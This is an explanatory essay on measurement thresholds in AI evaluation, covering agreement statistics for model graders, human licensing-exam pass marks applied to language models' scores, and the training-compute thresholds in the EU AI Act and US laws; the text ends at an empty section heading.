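Percent agreement is the share of items to which two graders give the same grade. A grader can get a high percentage without judging anything. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a report on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, the developers compared five candidate graders with physicians on 6,853 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time.

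Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of matching grades. Pe is the share that would match if each grader kept its own mix of grades but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the grader that always answers "met", Po and Pe are both 0.77, so kappa is 0.

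Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers match on six of ten yes-or-no items. Alpha is only 0.095, because both observers favor the same answer and would often match by chance. Unlike the basic kappa, alpha works with any number of graders and with missing grades, and on a five-point scale it can count a 1 against a 5 as a worse mismatch than a 4 against a 5.

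### The Landis and Koch labels

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, attached these labels to kappa:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Their paper is mostly about statistical tests, and they wanted consistent words to describe levels of agreement in its one worked example. In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans each sorted 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The published counts give kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, which are both "fair" on the paper's scale.

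Landis and Koch gave no argument for where they put the boundaries. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and recommended them only as benchmarks for discussing an example in their paper. They did not suggest that a kappa above 0.60 is good enough for any particular use.

Researchers have since used the labels as pass marks, but they don't agree on which label should count as a pass. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) cites a kappa of 0.60 as one industry standard for strong agreement and adds in a footnote that many texts argue for at least 0.80. The three model graders it compared with one another had an average kappa of 0.118, which is below both thresholds.

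### One set of grades with two labels

Suppose two graders each read 100 answers from a chatbot and mark them safe or unsafe.

| | Second grader: safe | Second grader: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First grader: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 90 of 100 answers, so Po is 0.90. Each calls 90% of answers safe, so by chance they would both say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Pe is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Alpha is almost the same, at 0.45.

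The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks, rather than grows, as one grade becomes rarer. With two possible grades, the formula for this estimate in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reduces to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the graders call unsafe. Here q is 0.1, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

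On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement on the same 100 pairs of grades is "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The second label has no basis, because the scale was never meant for AC1, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. The grader that always answers "met" has a kappa of 0, but its AC1 of 0.71 would count as "substantial" on the scale.

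In this example, kappa is the difference between two rates. When the first grader labels an answer "unsafe", the second agrees 5 times out of 10, or 50%. When the first labels an answer "safe", the second labels it "unsafe" 5 times out of 90, or about 6%. The difference is 0.44. If the test is meant to find unsafe answers, the 90% agreement is much less informative than the fact that each grader confirms only half of the other's "unsafe" labels.

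### Cutoffs that rise with the stakes

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, August 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. Of these, 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders and another five gave only percent agreement, so 31 did not correct for chance. Caban also estimated that about 80% of the papers used a coefficient that did not fit their design, reported it incompletely or left it out.

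To check the survey, Caban had three language models from different companies classify the same papers. The four sets of answers agreed well on which coefficient each paper reported (alpha 0.834), a fact anyone can look up, but much less on whether the coefficient suited the study (alpha 0.536). The individual estimates of misuse ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, so Caban rests the argument on the count of 26. The sample was chosen to cover known kinds of failure, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole field.

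Caban calls it a "category error" to apply the Landis and Koch scale to model graders, and proposes minimum values of alpha instead:

- 0.67 for exploratory tests of capability
- 0.70 for scoring safety, bias, fairness and risk
- 0.80 for scores that decide whether a developer may deploy a model or has met a legal requirement

These thresholds improve on the 1977 labels because they name one coefficient, so nobody can pass by switching to AC1, and because they are higher where a wrong grade would do more harm. The numbers themselves are hardly better justified. The 0.67 comes from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, where it is the minimum for tentative conclusions and 0.80 is the level for reliable ones. Caban marks the 0.70 and the deployment use of 0.80 as proposals. For a companion cutoff, on how closely simulated users match real ones, Caban concedes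 that 0.70 is a round number set just above 0.67. No calculation connects any of the three values to a rate of wrong decisions. Caban's own judgement of which papers misused a coefficient had an alpha of 0.536, which is below all three.

Whether a grader meets the cutoffs also depends on the mix of answers in the test. With 90% agreement, alpha is 0.45 if a tenth of the answers are unsafe, which is too low even for exploratory work. If half are unsafe, alpha is 0.80, which is just high enough for deployment decisions.

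A better-supported cutoff would start from the decision the grades will inform. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes from the University of York, notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. In the worked example, both graders call 10% of answers unsafe. If a developer releases models with no more than 12% unsafe answers, both graders lead to the same decision despite a kappa of 0.44. If the developer wants a list of unsafe answers to fix, the same kappa is a serious problem, because the graders produce two lists of ten with only five answers in common.

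Another option is to compare the automated grader with human graders doing the same task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports that its human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.801 and uses that figure as the baseline for models. This baseline measures the same quantity on the same material, so it is not borrowed from another setting, but it can still be low if the humans agree poorly.

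### Model graders measured against experts

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that some model graders agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another, though a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a grader will do on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) pooled 13 studies in which agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one of the studies it reviewed, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

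In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), no off-the-shelf model matched the agreement among physicians on all five clinical tasks. On one set of cases, Claude agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. Claude was the harshest grader on another set, with an average score of 71% against the physicians' 88%, and the most lenient on a third. Validating Claude on one of these tasks would not have justified relying on it for the others.

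Agreement varies within a single test too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The graders' overall kappas against a human consensus were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. For individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across the three models.

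Correlation, another common check, can be high even when a grader's marks are consistently far off. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared current models' marks with those of teaching assistants on 56 student projects, each marked out of 100. Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the teaching assistants, at 0.74, but its marks were 41 points lower on average. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation, 0.46, and the smallest bias, about 6 points too low. The models used a slightly different marking scheme and had no report of how the code ran, which may explain part of the gap. Opus might be useful for ranking students, but with a pass mark of 60 it would on average fail a student whom the teaching assistants gave 85.

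The experts used as the reference also disagree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark HealthBench, two physicians graded the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6%, for a kappa of 0.512. In the original benchmark, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model grader. If physicians reach only "moderate" agreement with each other, Caban's cutoff of 0.80 would disqualify them too. Caban accepts this. When three psychiatrists graded chatbot answers on mental health with an alpha of −0.203, worse than chance, Caban advised defining more precisely what they were grading rather than lowering the cutoff.

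### Whether the conventions are worth keeping

Supporters of a shared scale argue that readers can't interpret a coefficient of 0.55 on its own, and that common labels let them compare studies. Gwet agrees in *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, and finds the Landis and Koch scale acceptable if researchers account for the margin of error. In the 100-answer example, a 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.73, which spans four labels. Gwet recommends that researchers claim only a label that the data support with at least 95% probability.

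Kappa changes with the test set, which weakens the argument from comparability. Suppose an automated grader catches 90% of the answers that people call unsafe and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half the answers are unsafe, its kappa is 0.85, or "almost perfect". If 2% are unsafe, its kappa is 0.40, or "fair". Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappas can't be compared between studies except in broad terms.

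Some researchers blame kappa itself for low scores on rare labels and prefer other coefficients. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the negative values to the rarity of those violations, since a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when nearly every label is "no violation". This explanation is correct and is a good reason not to call the grader "poor", but it does not show that the grader works. On yes-or-no labels, a negative kappa means that the grader and the humans agreed on fewer violations than random labelling would produce. There may have been too few violations to learn whether the grader can spot them.

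*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over using AC1 instead of kappa. One side recommends AC1 because it is more stable in small, lopsided samples, and the other replies that it measures something different. For a safety test, a better remedy than moving to AC1 is to add enough unsafe answers to the sample and calculate agreement on them separately. The MAM-AI developers did this for criteria that physicians had marked "not met", which exposes a grader that approves everything.

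### Agreement and correct grades

All of these coefficients measure whether graders agree, and graders can agree on a wrong grade. Caban gives the example of a program that checks answers to "What is the capital of France?" by looking for the word "Paris". It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Two model graders trained on similar data could also share a mistake, and agreeing on it would raise their coefficient.

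Agreement with human grades is an imperfect measure of correctness, because a grader loses agreement when it is right and the human is wrong. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* matched on 75.6% of items. If each item had one right answer, and the physicians were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 86% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with each physician only about 86% of the time, while a grader that had learned to copy one physician's mistakes could score higher against that physician. Evaluators can get some evidence about correctness by planting answers with known errors and counting how many the grader catches.

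## Human pass marks applied to AI exam scores

Professional exams avoid some of the trouble with automated graders, because many of their questions have an answer key. The public also recognises their pass marks. Since 2023, researchers and developers have reported that language models pass, or nearly pass, the licensing exams for US doctors and lawyers. These results don't by themselves show that a model could do part of a doctor's or a lawyer's job, because examiners set the pass marks for human candidates, who need more than an exam score to get a licence.

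### How examiners set a pass mark

For most licensing exams, examiners decide how capable a new practitioner must be and then estimate what score someone at that level would get, rather than aiming to pass a fixed share of candidates. Cizek (1996), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, quotes the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who calls the required level the performance standard and the point on the score scale the passing score. The performance standard is the target property, and the passing score is a threshold on the proxy.

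The best-known way to get from one to the other is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971.

1. A panel of experts agrees on a picture of a candidate who is only just good enough to pass.
2. For each question, every panellist estimates what share of such candidates would answer correctly.
3. Panellists usually see each other's estimates, and often data on how real candidates did, and then revise their own.
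4. The average of all the estimates becomes the recommended pass mark.

Cizek gives an example with 13 judges and 10 questions. After the second round, the judges estimated that 88.5% of borderline candidates would get the easiest question right and 66.9% the hardest. The overall average was 73.8%, so a candidate needs 8 out of 10 to pass. The most lenient judge's estimates averaged 63% and the strictest judge's 79%, so a different panel could easily have set a different pass mark.

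A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because panellists may be unable to imagine a borderline candidate and keep that candidate in mind. Examiners still use it widely. The body that writes the US medical licensing exam chose a variation of it, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's *A peek inside the USMLE sausage factory* (2019), a post on a medical education blog.

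The panellists' estimates describe human candidates. Panellists know what borderline candidates tend to find hard because they have taught or supervised them. They don't know this about language models. A borderline model might get every rare disease right and miss a question that any student could answer. It could score at the pass mark with strengths and weaknesses nothing like those of the candidate the panel had in mind.

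### Equating and moving a pass mark

Examiners write new questions for each sitting, and some sets are harder than others, so they correct for the difference with a statistical adjustment called equating. If candidates of the same ability get 110 questions right on one version of an exam and 105 on a harder one, equating gives both results the same scaled score. The pass mark applies to scaled scores. Reshetar (2023), who directs assessment at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), explains that the multiple-choice part of the bar exam has a scale from about 40 to 200, and the whole Uniform Bar Exam has a 400-point scale. In February 2023, the pass marks that states and other jurisdictions had chosen ranged from 260 to 273.

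NCBE recently had to move these marks to a new bar exam, the NextGen UBE, and its process shows how much evidence examiners want before they reuse a threshold, even for the same kind of candidate. The new exam has different questions and a scale from 500 to 750. According to NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025), the organisation compared the scores of people who took both exams in 2024, gave more than 80 panellists from 43 jurisdictions two days of training on what a minimally qualified candidate looks like, and modelled how different marks would change pass rates. It then recommended that the old marks of 260 to 270 become 610 to 620.

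The marks also change over time. The committee in charge of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) reviews the mark for each of the exam's three parts, called Steps, about every three years. USMLE's *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1* (2024) lists the committee's evidence as physician panels, surveys, trends in candidates' performance and the precision of the scores. The mark for Step 2 CK, the clinical knowledge exam, rose from 214 to 218 for anyone who sat it from July 1, 2025, according to a notice from RCSI (2025), the Irish medical university.

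### What a pass certifies

McKinley and Donahue (2023), writing in NCBE's magazine, say the purpose of a licensing exam is to ensure that people who pass know enough to practise safely at entry level without supervision. To choose the content, NCBE surveys lawyers about which tasks they do and how important each one is. The exam then covers a sample of the knowledge and skills those tasks require. McKinley and Donahue acknowledge that the exam leaves out some of these because examiners can observe them better in small groups or under supervision, at school or early in practice.

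Their article uses a pyramid that the medical educator George Miller proposed in 1990, whose levels, from lowest to highest, are "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". It places the bar exam's multiple-choice and essay questions at "knows how". It places the performance test, in which candidates write a legal analysis from a file of documents, at "shows how", the highest level any part of the exam reaches.

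Other requirements for human doctors cover part of the difference. Medical students typically take Step 1 after two years of study and Step 2 CK after another year and a half or more of hospital rotations. Doctors take Step 3 after at least half a year of postgraduate training. Before doctors practise alone, supervisors have watched them take histories from confused patients and notice when something is wrong. The pass mark is therefore needed only to judge whether someone with that background knows enough.

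### ChatGPT and the 60% pass level

Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested ChatGPT on sample questions that the exam body released in June 2022. They removed questions with images from the original 376. The stated remainder is 350, but the counts for the three Steps add up to 343. ChatGPT answered each question in three formats: open-ended without the answer options, as printed, and as printed with a request to justify the choice. Physicians judged each answer accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. The table lists the share of accurate answers both with indeterminate answers excluded from the total and with them included.

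| Format | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 75.0% / 45.4% | 61.5% / 54.1% | 68.8% / 61.5% |
| As printed | 55.8% / 36.1% | 59.1% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 55.7% |
| As printed, with reasons | 64.5% / 41.2% | 52.4% / 49.5% | 65.2% / 59.8% |

The paper compared these scores with a pass level of approximately 60% and concluded that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold". Six of the nine scores are above 60% when indeterminate answers are left out, but only one is when they are included.

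Excluding indeterminate answers has the largest effect on Step 1. The percentages for the open-ended format imply that ChatGPT got 54 of 119 questions right and that 47 answers were indeterminate. Leaving those out raises the score from 45% (54 of 119) to 75% (54 of 72). Human candidates can't have questions dropped because their answers were unclear. On the printed version, 43 answers were right and 42 were indeterminate. A candidate who guessed at random among five options on those 42 could expect about eight more marks, for a score of 43%, well short of 60%.

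The missing image questions matter less. ChatGPT got about 169 of the 343 printed questions right across all three Steps, or 49%. Counting the 33 questions that the researchers removed as wrong answers would lower the score to 45%.

The 60% figure comes from USMLE's own *Scores & Transcripts*, which states that examinees typically need about 60% of multiple-choice items correct, but that the percentage varies by Step and between versions of the same Step. Step 3 also includes case simulations that can decide whether a candidate passes. The 60% is therefore a rough summary of many equated exams. Kung and colleagues applied it to a set of sample questions without an equated score, so a result within a few points of 60% can't show whether ChatGPT would have passed. The result also depends on which questions are used. In *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in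 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*, ChatGPT answered 57.7% of Step 2 CK practice questions from a commercial study platform correctly, and did worse on the harder ones.

Better models soon scored high enough that the exact pass mark no longer mattered. *Performance of GPT-4o and o1-Pro on United Kingdom Medical Licensing Assessment-style items* reports that GPT-4 averaged 86% on USMLE questions, which is a pass under any reasonable choice of questions, exclusions and scale. It remains unclear whether a pass means the same thing for a model as it does for a medical graduate.

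### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The score was 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Any jurisdiction would have passed a candidate with that score. The percentile, which attracted more attention, depends on who the other test takers are.

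Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of GPT-4's reported percentile. NCBE does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, and OpenAI's report did not explain the calculation. The likely source was a chart from a February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers.

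Martínez kept the 298 and changed the comparison group.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. For the last two groups no chart exists, so Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, so the average for the whole exam should be about 287.6. Martínez then estimated the spread of scores from New York's cutoff and pass rate. On this curve, 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below 298. The people who passed are the remaining 69%, and 31 of those 69 scored lower than GPT-4, which is 45%. (The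 paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which matches a score of 300.)

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first ran the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. The last two rows depend on the bell curve, but the fall from the 90th to the 68th percentile doesn't, because it comes from replacing one published chart with another. The right comparison group depends on the claim. For a claim about how GPT-4 compares with practising lawyers, it is the people who passed, though even they are new lawyers with no experience yet. Safety researchers face the same choice when they pick people for a human baseline.

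Martínez also examined the score of 298. In a repeat of the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of questions correctly, nearly matching the original 75.7%. Its score varied with the prompt, at 70.9% with only an instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and a tailored prompt. Among people who passed the exam, those two scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on the multiple-choice half.

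The written score is less reliable. Official graders use a detailed rubric, train for the task and first mark a common set of 30 essays without knowing who wrote them. Lawyers graded GPT-4's essays, and some of them were also researchers running the test. They reported no rubric and compared the essays with "representative good answers" that Maryland had published without scores.

GPT-4 would still have passed even with a large error in its essay marks. It scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 115 on the written half to reach 273, the highest pass mark in use. A written score of 115 is about the 5th percentile of first-time takers on Martínez's curve. The claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, however, depended on comparing it with an unrepresentative group.

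### Whether passing predicts competence

There is some evidence linking human doctors' exam scores to patient outcomes. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) summarises an analysis of nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania under more than 1,750 physicians. Patients whose physicians had higher exam scores were less likely to die in hospital and went home sooner. The researchers came from the organisation that makes the exam, and The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) presents objections to the study. The study is observational, so differences between the physicians' hospitals or patients could explain part of the result.

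The evidence for lawyers is weaker. *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (Washington State Bar News, 2026), which presents a way to become a lawyer without the exam, cites multiple studies that found bar results do not predict whether someone will be an effective or ethical lawyer. One compared new Nevada lawyers' bar results with ratings from supervisors, peers and judges, and found little relationship. But people who never pass do not practise, so such studies can't show how badly they would have done.

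Even strong evidence that people with higher exam scores give better care would not carry over to a language model. The habits that help people score well, such as years of study and close attention to detail, also help them care for patients, which is a plausible reason for the two to go together. A model can score well in other ways. Martínez points out that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, because its training included so much text. Every physician in the Pennsylvania study had also finished medical school and supervised training, so the study measured what a few extra points mean among people who were already qualified.

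In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), an Oxford-led randomised trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models' exam knowledge translates into practical help. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally turn to.

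Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

An exam question gives all the relevant facts and includes the right answer among its options. The participants had to decide which symptoms to mention, and they often left out important ones. They also had to pick the right suggestion from a conversation that might contain several. Doctors learn in training to ask for missing facts, and the exam body relies on that training when it sets the pass mark.

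The trial has limits. The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or give up sooner. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. A developer would have to run a similar trial to show that improvement. Higher exam scores would not show it, because the models in this trial already had the knowledge and most of the loss happened in their exchanges with users.

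GPT-4's bar exam results are a smaller sign of the same problem. Compared with people who passed, it scored at the 69th percentile on multiple choice and the 15th on the written half, which is closer to what lawyers do. The multiple-choice score alone would have led people to expect much better essays. The weak grading makes this comparison rough, and today's models write far better than GPT-4 did, so the result is little evidence of how well they do legal work.

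### Medals in mathematics

A medal cutoff has even less to do with competence at a job. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students under 20, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth 42 points in total. The organisers set the medal cutoffs afterwards from the contestants' scores, so the mark for gold changes from year to year. In 2025 it was 35, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored exactly that, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026).

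In July 2026, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at a top maths contest, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit and could not help their systems. The contest's organisers graded the solutions. These conditions make the comparison much fairer than in 2024, when Google's system reached a silver-medal score but took two to three days.

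Four more models got 42 out of 42 that month in a test by Deedy Das, an investor. Jurnalul noted that AI agents built on Claude had graded those answers, and that many news reports treated all six results as equivalent. The scores are probably right, but the official process checked only two of the six. Now that several systems have full marks, the contest can no longer show which is better, and the gold cutoff gives no information about any of them.

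### What an exam score can support

Exam scores have advantages as evidence about AI. Experts have reviewed the questions for relevance to the profession, and examiners have tested them on candidates before counting them toward scores. The answer key does not depend on a developer's opinion of its own model. McKinley and Donahue also argue, with examples, that bar questions require remembering rules and applying them to a set of facts. A model that gets 86% on medical licensing questions has shown that it can recall and apply a great deal of medicine.

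The pass mark helps because few readers know whether 76% on a bar exam is good. Knowing that new lawyers need 270 out of 400 gives them a sense of scale. The comparison is fair if the model answered a full set of questions under the usual scoring and whoever reports the result uses the scaled score and names the comparison group.

Martínez's replication supports the claim that GPT-4 got about 76% of the multiple-choice questions right, which converts to a scaled score of 158, where half of the usual pass mark is 135. The claim that GPT-4 is as good as a lawyer is about work for clients, and supporting it would require comparing the model's work with a lawyer's on the same cases.

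## Training compute as a legal stand-in for capability

The four-fifths rule and exam pass marks cause trouble when people apply them to quantities their authors never had in mind. Laws on advanced AI avoid this problem at first because their thresholds are written for the proxy itself. Legislators wanted to single out the most capable models, so they chose something developers can count, the amount of computation used in training, and set a cutoff for it. People still make mistakes when they treat the result as a measurement of ability or danger, or count something other than what the law counts.

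### How developers count training compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by running text through the model and correcting its predictions. Most of this happens in pretraining, on a very large body of text. Later training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning (practice with rewards), improves particular skills. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all these stages, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

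In guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate it:

C = N × L × H × U

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the first formula, N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H their peak speed and U the share of that speed they achieve. In the second, which suits many language models, P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. By the second formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The EU's cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 130 times as high. By the first formula, 10,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach the cutoff in about 23 days.

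### What happens above 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators are supposed to judge this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission has yet to specify those tools, so in practice regulators rely mostly on a presumption in the same article that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines explain how this presumption works.

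1. Before the main pretraining run, the developer estimates how much compute the model will use in total.
2. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, with the figure and the method behind it. If it is below, the developer must keep watching the total for as long as the model is in development or use.
3. Once the model meets the condition, the developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and protect it against theft.
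4. The developer may contest the presumption by arguing that this particular model does not match the most advanced ones. It can submit benchmark results, including forecasts, and details of the model's design. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are no ground for an exemption, because the Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.
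5. The Commission can designate a model below the line if its abilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 experts. The criteria include the size of the training data and the number of users.
6. The Commission can change the figure, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a kind of EU legislation that is quicker to pass than a new law.

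The EU AI Act includes steps for contesting and designation because its drafters expected the proxy to be wrong in both directions. An explanatory passage of the Act states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This standard calls for evidence linking the compute figure to those properties, and critics can judge the figure against it.

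The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed other parts of the law, but they did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

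The 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023. Pistillo and Villalobos (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025) counted around 20 models above it at the end of 2024. In April, Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update even though experts and EU governments had urged one. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In September, Ansari's survey of ways to regulate AI after training (*Beyond Training*, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

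The delay matters because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models of the day. The Commission accepts that this level will rise, but the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays the same. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 was probably close to the best in the world. One trained with the same amount in 2026 could be well behind, but regulators would still presume that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can correct for this only case by case, when a developer contests the presumption and officials consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

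### The 10²⁶ line in the United States

US measures have used a line ten times higher.

| Measure | Line | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ at a cost above $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
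| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | In force since January 2026 |

President Biden's executive order required developers of models above its training-compute threshold to report to the federal government, including on their safety tests. The threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had crossed it by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order a few weeks later.

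An early draft of SB 1047 included capability in its threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos note that it would also have covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. The compute needed to qualify would have fallen as training became more efficient. The final bill dropped this clause and kept the fixed 10²⁶ threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asking whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and mainly imposes disclosure duties.

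A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities under the EU AI Act but is not a frontier model under California law.

### Why legislators chose compute

Regulating dangerous abilities directly would be simpler in principle, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, when someone may already have misused or stolen it (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). They can know how much computation training will use before they start, because they plan and pay for it in advance.

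Compute is also easier to measure than capability. Two auditors with the same chip logs should get about the same number, but the same can't be expected of two panels judging how dangerous a model is. A compute threshold also exempts most companies from the rules. Belfield expected that only a few firms could afford frontier training runs, and only one or two a year each.

The link to capability comes from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. Belfield acknowledges that the case for regulating by compute would be much weaker if scaling failed or if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed.

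Legislators care about harm, and even a perfect prediction of capability would not fully predict it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability itself an imperfect proxy for risk. A model's risk also depends on who uses it, for what, and which safeguards the developer has added.

The EU presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Nobody has measured the model's abilities at that point, and notifying the Commission does not amount to a finding that it is dangerous.

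### Reading "below the line" as "safe"

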